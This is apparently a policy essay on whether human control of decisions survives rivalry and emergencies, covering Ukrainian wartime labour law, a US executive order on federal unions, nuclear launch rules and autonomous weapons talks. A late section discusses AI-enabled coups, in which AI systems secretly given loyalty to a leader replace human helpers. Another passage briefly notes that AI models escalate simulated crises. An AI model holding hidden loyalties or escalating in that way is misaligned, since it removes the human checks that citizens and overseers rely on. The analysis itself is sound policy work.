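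Workers at critical enterprises also have a strong reason not to complain about long hours, because their employers can "reserve" them, which protects them from mobilisation. A law described in UNN's *Zelenskyy signed a law on booking defense industry workers* extended this protection to defence workers whose military registration is not in order, but lets employers dismiss those who don't correct it. A man who could be sent to the front if he lost his job might put up with a 65-hour week. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody works longer than the law allows.

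### Parliament adds some limits

In 2025, while the war continued, Ukraine's parliament restored some protection. Law 4412-IX of 1 May, in force since 14 June, limits the suspension of an employment contract to 90 days (Wolf Theiss, *Navigating labour relations in wartime*, 2025). Without a limit, an employer could keep someone formally employed but unpaid for years.

Either side may start a suspension. According to Odynokova and Voynarovska (2025), in *Recent legal reforms in labour relations and student employment*, the parties can also agree to extend it until martial law ends. The limit therefore mainly protects employees who can refuse an extension. Someone who expects to lose their job by refusing will probably agree to another year without pay.

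The same law covers people who stop coming to work because of the fighting. An employer may not dismiss a person for unauthorised absence if the workplace is in an area of active hostilities, according to Avellum's *Amendments to labour relations regulation during martial law*, but it doesn't have to pay them. Employers and employees must also stay reachable and report new contact details within ten days, which Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* lists among the main changes.

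These changes show that wartime pressure does not always keep removing protections until the war ends. Parliament passed the first law three weeks into the invasion, when nobody knew which firms would survive. Three years later, it could see which powers employers were using and where the gaps were. However, it kept the 60-hour week and the shorter weekly rest, the measures the war effort depends on most.

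### A derogation that Ukraine chose not to make

The European Social Charter is a Council of Europe treaty on rights at work and social protection. Article F lets states derogate from the Charter in the same kinds of emergency as Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state that derogates must keep the Council's secretary general informed of the measures and the reasons for them, and must report when they end.

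Ukraine has not used Article F. The social policy ministry told the Ombudsperson that this was deliberate, because the procedure takes a lot of resources and others might see a derogation as weakening Ukraine's international position on human rights.

The second reason is more convincing than the first. Ukraine notified a derogation from the Convention in 2022, so it could handle the paperwork. It was also asking European governments for weapons and EU membership, and had good reason to avoid announcing that it was departing from European labour standards.

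Because Ukraine did not derogate, the Charter still applies to it in full. The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors the treaty, can judge the wartime law by its usual standards. In its questionnaire, the Committee asks governments about occupations in which people may work more than 60 hours a week, and Ukraine's limit is exactly 60. But Ukraine never had to list its restrictions for the Council, justify each one as a wartime necessity or promise to report when they ended. A formal derogation would have looked worse, but it would have left a clearer record for holding the government to account after the war.

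In June 2024 the Ombudsperson also asked Ukraine's Constitutional Court to strike down some of the rules on leave. The case had reached the court's Grand Chamber by October, and the Ombudsperson did not mention a judgment in comments of June 2025.

The rules on leave deserve to be challenged because, even after the emergency ends, employees do not get back everything they lost. If an employer grants only 24 of the 31 days of paid leave an employee is entitled to each year, the employee misses 28 days over four years. When martial law ends, the employer may grant those days as unpaid leave and decide when the employee takes them. The employee regains the right to 31 paid days a year but never recovers the four weeks of pay.

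### What will remain after martial law

All provisions of Law 2136-IX apply only during martial law, so the 40-hour week should return automatically when martial law ends. Other changes may last longer because parliament put them in the Labour Code.

In July 2022 Ukraine's parliament created a simplified labour regime for small and medium-sized firms, and for employees who earn more than eight times the minimum wage. Under it, employers and employees can set working hours, rest, pay and grounds for dismissal in individual contracts. The usual objection is that most employees can't negotiate such terms freely, because they need the job more than the employer needs them. Parliament presented the regime as a wartime measure, but it is part of the Labour Code, so employers who have got used to it could ask parliament to keep it by amending the clause on its duration.

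Another addition to the Code lets employers dismiss staff if military action has destroyed the workplace. This makes little practical difference, because employers could already dismiss people when they reorganised production.

Parliament has also passed general labour legislation during the war. In October 2026 it adopted a new health and safety law despite union warnings, according to IndustriALL's *Ukraine health and safety law and workers' rights* (2026). IndustriALL, an international federation of industrial unions, was concerned about people in dangerous jobs. Ukraine's Federation of Trade Unions warned that the law might narrow workers' social guarantees, and UNN reported that Andriy Klochko, a member of parliament, considered the warnings well founded. Because the law is separate from the martial-law rules, any loss of guarantees would probably continue in peacetime.

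In early September 2026 the cabinet again sent parliament a draft to replace the 1971 labour code. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал reports in *Не обновлялся с 1971 года* (2026) that the draft would lengthen annual leave, allow digital contracts and adopt European standards. Longer leave would improve on the pre-war rules, so parliament is not simply making the wartime cuts permanent.

Even so, the draft could change what employees automatically get back when martial law ends. They will regain whatever protections the Labour Code contains on that day, which may not be those it contained in February 2022. If parliament rewrites the Code during the war, it will be deciding which protections return at a time when unions can't strike over the decision.

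### An American order without a war

On 27 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14,251, which ended collective bargaining rights in many federal agencies. The United States was not fighting a major war at the time, and the 2026 war with Iran began eleven months later.

The order relies on a section of the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, the law that gives federal employees the right to join unions and bargain. Congress exempted a few agencies from the start, including the CIA and the FBI. It also let the president exclude any other agency, or part of one, on two conditions quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). The agency must have intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative or national security work as "a primary function". The president must also determine that the bargaining rules can't apply to it in a way consistent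 with national security. The section doesn't require an emergency and sets no time limit.

Every president since 1978 except Joe Biden has used this power, usually for particular offices. Trump's order appears to be the largest use so far. It excluded the departments of State, Justice and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, nearly all of Defense, Energy and the Treasury, and parts of several others. A second order added more agencies in August 2025.

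The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that the March order took bargaining rights from about two-thirds of the federal workforce. Raymond, a Reuters journalist citing court filings, reported that the order affected about 75% of the roughly one million federal workers whom unions represent, or about 750,000 people.

The order is an exemption with no end date. Unlike most exemptions, it withdrew bargaining rights from employees who had been bargaining for decades.

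### The government's reasons

The White House said in a fact sheet that the excluded agencies work on matters such as defence, border security, energy security and pandemics, and that unions delay their work. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, said that union contracts made it harder, for example, to dismiss poor performers, order people back to the office and carry out large-scale layoffs.

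Some of this concern is reasonable. An agency that responds to cyberattacks may need to move staff overnight, and a duty to negotiate could hinder that. The case for exempting a nurse in a veterans' hospital is much less clear. The order also let most of the agencies' police officers, security guards and firefighters keep their bargaining rights, although their work is closer to security than most. The exception was the Bureau of Prisons, whose staff belong exclusively to one of the unions that sued.

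According to Government Executive (2026), the unions say that national security is a pretext to punish them for criticising Trump's policies and challenging them in court. The fact sheet gave this claim some support when it said that certain unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda" and that Trump supports partnerships with unions "who work with him".

Competition with other countries explains little of this. Bargaining takes managers' time, but it is hard to see how a foreign power benefits when a clerk at the Environmental Protection Agency files a grievance. Federal employees were already barred from striking, so the order did not prevent stoppages in an emergency.

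The order may still affect human involvement. A contract that slows mass layoffs also slows an agency that wants to replace its staff with software. A contract that makes dismissal difficult protects poor performers, but it can also protect an official who refuses to do something unlawful. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats that kind of discretion as one reason states stay responsive to their citizens. But none of these contracts requires a person to make a decision, and an agency could automate many decisions while keeping all its unions.

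### What the courts have done

The unions have mainly argued that Trump retaliated against them for speech the Constitution protects, and that the 1978 law doesn't allow an exclusion this broad.

In California, a district judge blocked the order in June 2025 because of the first argument. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that injunction in August and cancelled it in February 2026. The appeals judges assumed for the sake of argument that the unions had shown signs of retaliation, but ruled for the government because it had shown that Trump would have signed the order anyway. They deferred somewhat to the president on national security and held that an order could cover too many agencies without being retaliatory.

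The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the order exceeds the 1978 law. Judge John Owens stressed that the ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction and that a full record might lead to a different result.

The second argument has had more success in Washington, where District Judge Paul Friedman repeatedly found the order likely unlawful. But the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court there, suspended his first injunction in May 2025 because the union had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Judge Michelle Childs dissented and called the government's national security claims "vague assertions", Raymond reported.

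Teachers in the schools that the Defense Department runs for military families did keep their protection. Friedman ruled in August 2025 that Trump had exceeded the law by treating these roughly 14,000 teachers as mainly engaged in national security work, according to Government Executive (2025). The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Friedman's injunction in *Federal Education Association v. Trump* (2025). If the figure of 750,000 affected workers is right, the case covers about one in fifty of them.

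The D.C. Circuit heard arguments about the wider ban in December 2025. The Justice Department had argued in a filing that the president need not cite a specific national security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Union Ban Tests Presidential Power Before DC Circuit*. If the courts accept that, the two conditions in the 1978 law will hardly restrict a president, because judges can't weigh an exclusion against a threat that nobody has described.

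While the court cases continue, unions can't get a decision from the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) either. The FLRA normally settles disputes between agencies and unions, but it has put cases under the two orders on hold. Several unions asked it to change its rules so that a union could demand a decision and, if the FLRA did not answer within 180 days, treat the silence as a refusal and challenge it in court. They argued that waiting indefinitely has much the same effect as assuming the orders are valid. The FLRA rejected the request on 30 June in its *Decision on Petition for Amendment of Rules* (2026), saying it was prudent to wait for the courts.

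Delay has favoured the government. The personnel office at first told agencies not to cancel union contracts until the courts had ruled, then changed its advice. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Shields Federal Union Rights as Agencies Cancel Pacts* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration were among the agencies that cancelled theirs. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that agencies could largely repair the harm by reinstating the contracts if the unions won. But reinstatement repairs less of the harm as time passes, because contracts expire and members stop paying dues.

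In August 2026 a judge ordered the Department of Veterans Affairs to maintain its contracts with the American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union. An appeals panel then found that the judge had gone too far into the details of particular contract terms (Wagner, 2026, *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA’s contested union contract expiration*). On 20 November the judge said the department was "subverting" the order. But the order was on hold by then, and the judge could not modify it because its scope was central to the department's appeal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

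### Congress and the veto

Congress gave the president this power and can revoke it, and the House of Representatives has tried twice. In 2025 it passed a defence bill that would have blocked the order at the Pentagon and other agencies, but the Senate removed the provision, according to *Union renews call for lawmakers to override Trump’s anti-union EO* (Wagner, 2026). In December 2025 the House passed a separate bill, the Protect America's Workforce Act, to restore the lost rights. On its campaign page, *CALL*, the union federation AFL-CIO has been urging people to call their senators about the bill.

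The Senate had not agreed by the November 2026 midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of both chambers starting in January. *Post-midterms, federal unions push for pay raise, restoration of bargaining rights* (Wagner, 2026) reports that union leaders hoped for action even before the new members arrived. AFGE, the federation in the Veterans Affairs case, quickly drew up a list of priorities for Congress (AFGE, 2026).

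A majority in both chambers may not be enough, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The unions' best chance is probably to attach the change to a bill the president needs, such as the yearly defence bill. Otherwise they may have to wait for the courts or for a new president in January 2029, who could revoke the order without Congress.

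### Who has to act

Ukraine's 60-hour week will end when martial law does, and anyone who wants to keep it will have to persuade parliament to pass a new law. The American order isn't tied to any such event, so it stays in force unless its opponents win a final court judgment, a two-thirds vote in Congress or a presidential election.

Tying a suspension's end to an event does not firmly guarantee when it will end. Ukraine's parliament has to approve each extension of martial law, usually for 90 days, but it votes on the whole package. A member who thinks the 60-hour week has lasted too long can't use that vote to oppose it without also voting to end martial law during an invasion. Removing or limiting a single measure takes a separate law, as with the 2025 limit on contract suspensions. The measures might also continue after the fighting ends. British ministers prolonged the legal "war period"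 for years after 1945, much as Higgs's ratchet would predict.

A legislature that lets a government suspend human review in an emergency could avoid both problems by giving that suspension its own short expiry date. Ministers would then have to defend the suspension in a separate vote, and the reviewers would return if they lost. The vote would be most useful if ministers also had to report how many decisions had gone without review and how much time this had saved. Ukraine's parliament had no such figures for the 60-hour week and had only a record showing no complaints.

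## Where has human control survived intense rivalry?

Political leaders have kept the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves through decades of rivalry, and most nuclear-armed states now promise not to give it to AI. If competition reliably pushed people out of decisions, it should have done so here first. The rivals are the strongest military powers in the world, a missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and a state that decides too slowly may not survive.

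### What the nuclear powers have promised

In an August 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, would not call this an agreement. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he described it as the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting.

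The 2022 American, British and French promise covers more than the one Biden and Xi made, because it includes "informing" the decision. That stage mattered in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and waited for other evidence, which never came. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so replacing him with software would not have broken a rule that covers only the final decision, but it would probably have broken the 2022 promise.

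India told a disarmament conference in February 2026 that its nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found no clear official position on this from Israel or North Korea. The states that have promised human control have not agreed on what it means, and the major powers are not discussing how to enforce it.

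### How firmly American law holds

The United States has made this promise in several legal forms, and the strictest no longer applies. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied Biden's memorandum NSM-25, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Agencies could waive some of the framework's other safeguards for a year at a time, but the waiver clause did not cover the nuclear prohibition.

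The ban lapsed in June 2026, when President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance. The new memorandum's public text has no nuclear clause, though its classified annex might. Nothing suggests that Trump wanted to automate launches. A month before the memorandum, his administration had told the other NPT members that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". But a Pentagon lawyer worried about a particular project could have cited the old ban, and a diplomatic promise is much less useful for that purpose.

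A US statute, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, also declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi reads this as covering the commanders who execute an order as well as the president who gives it. But the section is only a statement of policy and sets no penalty. The House had approved a stronger measure, a ban on spending federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control. *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), from the Quaker lobby group FCNL, describes how the softer wording replaced the ban in the compromise bill.

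The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of June 2026 would bar the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had sought since 2023. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft doesn't cover targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from that too. Software could therefore choose the targets and the number of warheads for each, as long as a person gave the order to launch.

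### Russia and the Perimeter system

Russia has promised less, and has not committed to having a person approve every launch. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, it stated that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top leaders. In wider talks on military AI, Russia accepts human control as an important limit but opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define them.

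The vague wording matters because Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automated command system that the Soviet Union put into service in January 1985. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. It is meant to let Russia retaliate even if an attack kills everyone who could give the order.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build the Perimeter nuclear launch system, gave the best-known account of how it works. A senior leader first has to switch it on during a crisis. It then monitors seismic, light, radiation and pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detects explosions, it checks whether it can still communicate with the general staff. If it can, it does nothing, on the assumption that someone is alive to decide. If it cannot, it passes the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they decide to launch, command rockets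 take off and transmit launch orders by radio to the remaining missiles.

On this account, a person must act at the beginning and at the end, and the machine only determines that the people in between are dead. Other descriptions suggest that Perimeter can also launch without the duty officers. Outsiders can't check which is right, or whether Russia has changed the system since. If the fully automatic version exists, it is the clearest case of a state handing its gravest decision to a machine, and rivalry with the United States was a large part of the reason. Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles could destroy Moscow before they could respond.

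Even so, Perimeter did not start a race. The United States has had four decades to copy it and is not known to have done so, although in the two-player game described earlier, once one side removes humans from its decisions, the other does better by doing the same. Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's leading expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, told ChinaTalk that Moscow automated because it didn't trust its own people to use the weapons, not because it saw a large strategic advantage. Britain faces the same danger of losing its leaders but relies on people to respond. Each prime minister writes letters telling missile submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed.

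Perimeter may also have given Soviet leaders more time to think. Yarynich argued that a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real instead of launching at once. If so, automating the last resort helped keep human judgment in the more important decision of whether to believe the warning.

### Why the nuclear rule costs so little

A state gains little from a faster decision if its weapons can survive an attack. Suppose all of a country's missiles are on land, and a surprise strike would destroy them within thirty minutes. Its leader must decide before then or lose the ability to retaliate. But if the country also has a submarine hidden at sea with enough warheads to destroy the attacker's cities, the leader can wait until the next day and still retaliate, so a machine that could respond in one second would add almost nothing.

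But an error could destroy the country that made it, because a mistaken launch would invite retaliation. In the original game, each side scored 4 if both kept their humans and 2 if both dropped them. If only one side dropped them, it scored 5 and the other scored 1. Accounting for accidents lowers the expected score of any side that drops its humans by 2.

| | B keeps humans | B drops humans |
|---|---|---|
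| **A keeps humans** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A drops humans** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps humans involved, A gets a payoff of 4 by keeping them too and 3 by dropping them. If B drops them, A gets 1 by keeping them and 0 by dropping them. A does better by keeping humans involved whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both keep them and each gets 4.

The accident cost has the same effect as a fine of 2, but nobody has to detect the violation or collect the money. This may be why the rule can survive without inspections, which would be very hard to arrange. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) considers agreements on the subject unlikely because states could not verify them. B would also suffer from A's accidents, so B has reason to want A to be careful. But A can't protect itself from B's accidents by automating, so those accidents don't change A's choice.

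McGuire's experience in government supports this explanation. In his view, leaving the first decision to the president has little downside beyond "a very stressful few minutes", while taking it away from the president would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. When McGuire proposed the American commitment in 2021, defence officials found it odd and asked why anyone would want AI to make the decision. They let it through partly because they had more pressing concerns, whereas officials who expected the rule to slow them down would have fought it.

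The nuclear rule is therefore a counterexample to only half of the claim. It shows that human control can last even between rivals who are ready to destroy each other. But it doesn't show that a rule can last when obeying it is a serious disadvantage, because this rule requires very little.

Leaders also have a personal reason to keep nuclear launch decisions for themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are even less willing than other leaders to hand over important choices. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, may order a launch. This motive would remain even if machines never made mistakes, but it protects only the ruler's control. A ruler who worries that missile crews might refuse an order has a reason to replace them with machines, which is roughly how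 McGuire explains Perimeter.

### What could raise the price

The payoffs above depend on submarines staying hidden. Retired lieutenant general John Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warns that AI that reliably locates them could make a state less confident that it can retaliate (Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). McGuire doubts anyone can keep hiding vessels hundreds of feet long, and would not rely on it even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, but says a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces.

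If submarines became easy to find, a state that acted first could hope to disarm its enemy, and the payoff from being the only side to drop humans would rise. In the game, the rule stops being self-enforcing once that payoff exceeds 6, because even after subtracting 2 for accidents, A would get more than the 4 it gets by keeping its humans. States might also adopt "launch on warning," firing before the enemy's warheads land. Su and colleagues report that the United States already has this option and that American officials suspect China of developing one. A person can still make the decision under launch on warning, but has very little time.

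Decision times are even shorter in South Asia. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, one of them near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI in its response. Pakistan didn't launch a nuclear weapon, which suggests its leaders were able to risk taking a nuclear strike before deciding how to respond. They might not have had that choice in a larger attack.

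Better machines could also weaken the rule, because they would make fewer mistakes. If an accidental launch would mean a loss of 200 points and automation brings a 1% chance of one, the expected loss is 2 points. If improved software cuts the chance to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to 0.8. If only A removes its humans, it then gets 4.2 points, slightly more than the 4 it gets by keeping them, and both sides are back in the original trap. The same could happen if leaders merely believed the software was this safe. They have some reason to be cautious about current models, since several studies have found that AI models readily escalate simulated crises, sometimes to nuclear use.

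Vaddi thinks that humans would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons even if AI became better at analysis, because the decision is political. A president has to judge how the enemy's people and the president's own voters will react, and if calculation alone were enough, governments could have left the decision to ordinary computers long ago. This argument is persuasive about the order to launch but less so about everything that leads up to it.

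McGuire and Vaddi want AI in early warning and decision support, where it could give a president more time and better information. Su and colleagues worry about automation bias here too, since a president with ten minutes and a single recommendation on the screen may approve it without much thought. Vaddi also imagines a future in which a president approves one general option and autonomous weapons then find and strike the targets, though no American nuclear delivery system can do this today. In that case, a person would still decide to use nuclear weapons but might not decide whether to use each one.

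### The landmine ban and Russia's neighbours

Landmines are a case in which a widely accepted rule did give way. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines that explode when somebody steps on them or comes near, but allows similar charges that a soldier sets off by hand. Although the states that negotiated it wanted to spare civilians, not to preserve human decisions, the treaty in effect requires a person to decide on each explosion.

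Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the convention. In a joint statement in March, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states argued that the military threat to NATO members next to Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted their forces to be free to choose any weapon that might help defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland announced its plan to withdraw two weeks later, also citing the long-term threat from Russia. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026.

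Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the convention, although no clause permits this. The negotiators had tried to prevent states from leaving during a war, but they could not make a country under invasion comply.

The withdrawals fit the claim well. Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Its neighbours therefore faced a rival not bound by the rule, and they accepted that disadvantage only while an invasion seemed unlikely. Mines are also most useful to a small army that has to slow a large one along a long border. Accidents don't restrain governments much here, because a mine that kills a farmer years later, though tragic, doesn't threaten the state that laid it.

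Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban. Its government regretted Finland's decision to leave and argued that weakening the ban would reduce the stigma attached to mines everywhere. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with Finland's 1,300, so obeying the ban is probably easier for Norway. Still, its decision shows that having a threatening neighbour does not by itself lead a country to leave.

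### When rivals accept limits

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared past attempts to limit weapons and concluded that a limit works only when it is both desirable and feasible. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising but has little military value. A limit is feasible when the line between what is allowed and forbidden is clear, states can comply and check that others do, and only a few states need to agree.

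Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an inspection has to reveal enough to show whether a state is cheating, but not so much that it helps an enemy to attack. Many possible agreements fail because no inspection does both. The problem is severe for autonomous weapons. To confirm that a drone waits for a person's approval, an inspector would have to examine its software, which might also show how to jam or deceive it. The manufacturer could also change the software within an hour of the inspector leaving.

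| Condition | Human decision on nuclear launch | Landmine ban | Human control of autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military gain from breaking the rule | Small while submarines stay hidden | Large for a small army with a long border | Probably large, and growing |
| Horror at what the rule prevents | Very great | Great | Disputed |
| Clear line | Fairly clear for the order to launch, but not for earlier steps | Clear | Unclear |
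| Checks that don't expose secrets | None known | Possible for stockpiles and minefields | None known |
| States that need to agree | Nine | Any likely enemy | Dozens |

The landmine ban met most of the other conditions but still lost members once the military gain became large. The nuclear rule has no inspections but has survived so far because the gain is small. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the military gain matters more than the quality of the inspections.

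The ban on blinding lasers supports the same conclusion. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, cites it as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread, and wants them to do the same for some autonomous weapons. But armies had little need for lasers that permanently blind enemies because they could already shoot them, whereas drones that find their own targets would keep working when jamming cuts the radio link.

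McGuire, the official who proposed the nuclear commitment, applies the same reasoning to American policy, arguing that a general refusal to use fully autonomous weapons is "probably not a militarily viable posture" and that this is why the United States has opposed a ban on them. The government and its main rivals are the same in both cases, but the government expects to lose more by requiring human control over these weapons than over nuclear ones.

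### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments agreed to begin work on international rules for autonomous weapons. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Before the conference, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that the United States had proposed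 a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, but its supporters gave way on the last night of talks, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By about two in the morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Experts now have two years to write the instrument, and its legal force is still unsettled.

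Løvold, who wanted a treaty, calls this a process without commitment that gives the United States and Russia a veto over any binding rule. That seems a fair description of the text, but the concessions kept both countries in the talks. Rules that bound only states without advanced drones would have protected few people. The agreement also leaves a binding protocol possible, although every party would have to accept it.

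The main opponents of binding rules were two of the world's largest arms producers, which fits the claim about competition. But Pakistan, which is in an intense arms rivalry with India, has still proposed elements for a treaty and told the conference that the decision would make or break the CCW's credibility. A state that expects to fall behind in an arms race has a good reason to want everyone to stop, so rivalry can create support for a rule as well as opposition.

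Supporters of a treaty have another route under Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol. The UN secretary-general must then ask all the other parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 states) agrees, a negotiating conference open to every country follows, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a ban. Governments could also negotiate outside the CCW.

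When states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree on a landmine ban in the 1990s, some of them wrote a separate treaty. It led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would have the same weakness, because its members could easily comply only until one of them felt threatened by a country that had not signed.

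## Would rules confined to civilian life still protect human influence?

If the largest military powers stay outside any treaty and lawmakers keep the present exemptions, human-involvement rules will apply mostly to civilian life. Someone turned down by a bank or welfare office could still ask for a human to review the case. But these rules would not stop a government from replacing with machines the soldiers and intelligence officers whose cooperation it now needs. That loss is serious if the need for their cooperation has been protecting everyone else, but much smaller if parliaments and courts can control an army whether people or machines serve in it.

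### Why a government's dependence on people matters

*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that states stay responsive because they need people. It draws on Charles Tilly, who traced inclusive institutions to the state's need for taxes and soldiers, and on Margaret Levi, who showed how much tax collection relies on people paying voluntarily. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the security services. Those people can refuse particular orders, and if the government harms the population they come from, they can overthrow it or let others overthrow it.

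Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this to a sudden seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who has tried to take over a country has needed many helpers. If AI systems could do the helpers' work, a small group might seize power without them, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader or their makers had secretly given them a loyalty.

The argument has six steps, and history supports only the first three.

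| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials | History, well established |
| This need made governments more responsive | History, though other causes contributed |
| Refusal by soldiers or officials has sometimes stopped an abuse of power | History, with many cases of obedience on the other side |
| AI will be able to replace most of these people | Conjecture, though partial replacement has begun |
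| Governments that no longer need people will stop serving them | Conjecture, with oil states as the nearest comparison |
| Citizens will then be unable to reverse the change | Conjecture |

The fifth row draws a comparison with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on taxing their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers spend much of the oil money on their citizens but allow them little political power. That resembles the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people live well but lose their influence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

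Only part of this leverage lies in the exempt areas. Taxpayers would lose theirs if AI did most of the economy's work. That would happen mainly in ordinary companies, and a right to have a person review a decision wouldn't prevent it. Most officials are civilians too. The exemptions mainly leave governments free to replace soldiers and intelligence officers, whom they rely on when people stop obeying voluntarily.

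### The soldiers who held back in Seoul

On the evening of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The opposition had a majority there, and the constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law. Soldiers landed by helicopter, and some broke windows and entered the main building. Before enough members had arrived for a vote, Yoon told the army's special warfare command to "break down the door and pull out those inside", according to the ruling in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

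The soldiers did not clear the chamber. *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* (Parsons, 2025) describes special forces retreating, some bowing in apology to the legislators. The Assembly needed 151 of its 300 members to end martial law, and 190 voted for it. If the troops had removed 40 of those 190, the vote would have failed.

The Constitutional Court, which dismissed Yoon in April 2025, said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because of both citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Citizens and lawmakers had physically blocked the soldiers. Other troops obeyed orders that night, entering the election commission and photographing its computer system, and at least three generals appear to have helped plan the operation. The judges who later tried Yoon also found that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been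 efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force, so some of the restraint may have come from those giving the orders. Still, a force that fully carried out the order would probably have stopped the vote.

This result came from South Korea having an army made of people, not from a rule requiring human involvement. An army can lose that protection by buying machines to replace its soldiers, without anyone repealing a law.

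Such refusals are also unreliable. In Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), Ellen Nohle proposes a legally protected right for soldiers to refuse orders that break constitutional or international limits on the use of force, partly on the grounds that ordinary people tend to err on the side of obedience even when they have no legal duty to obey. Soldiers can also defy a president for bad reasons. South Korean generals took power themselves in 1961 and again in 1979.

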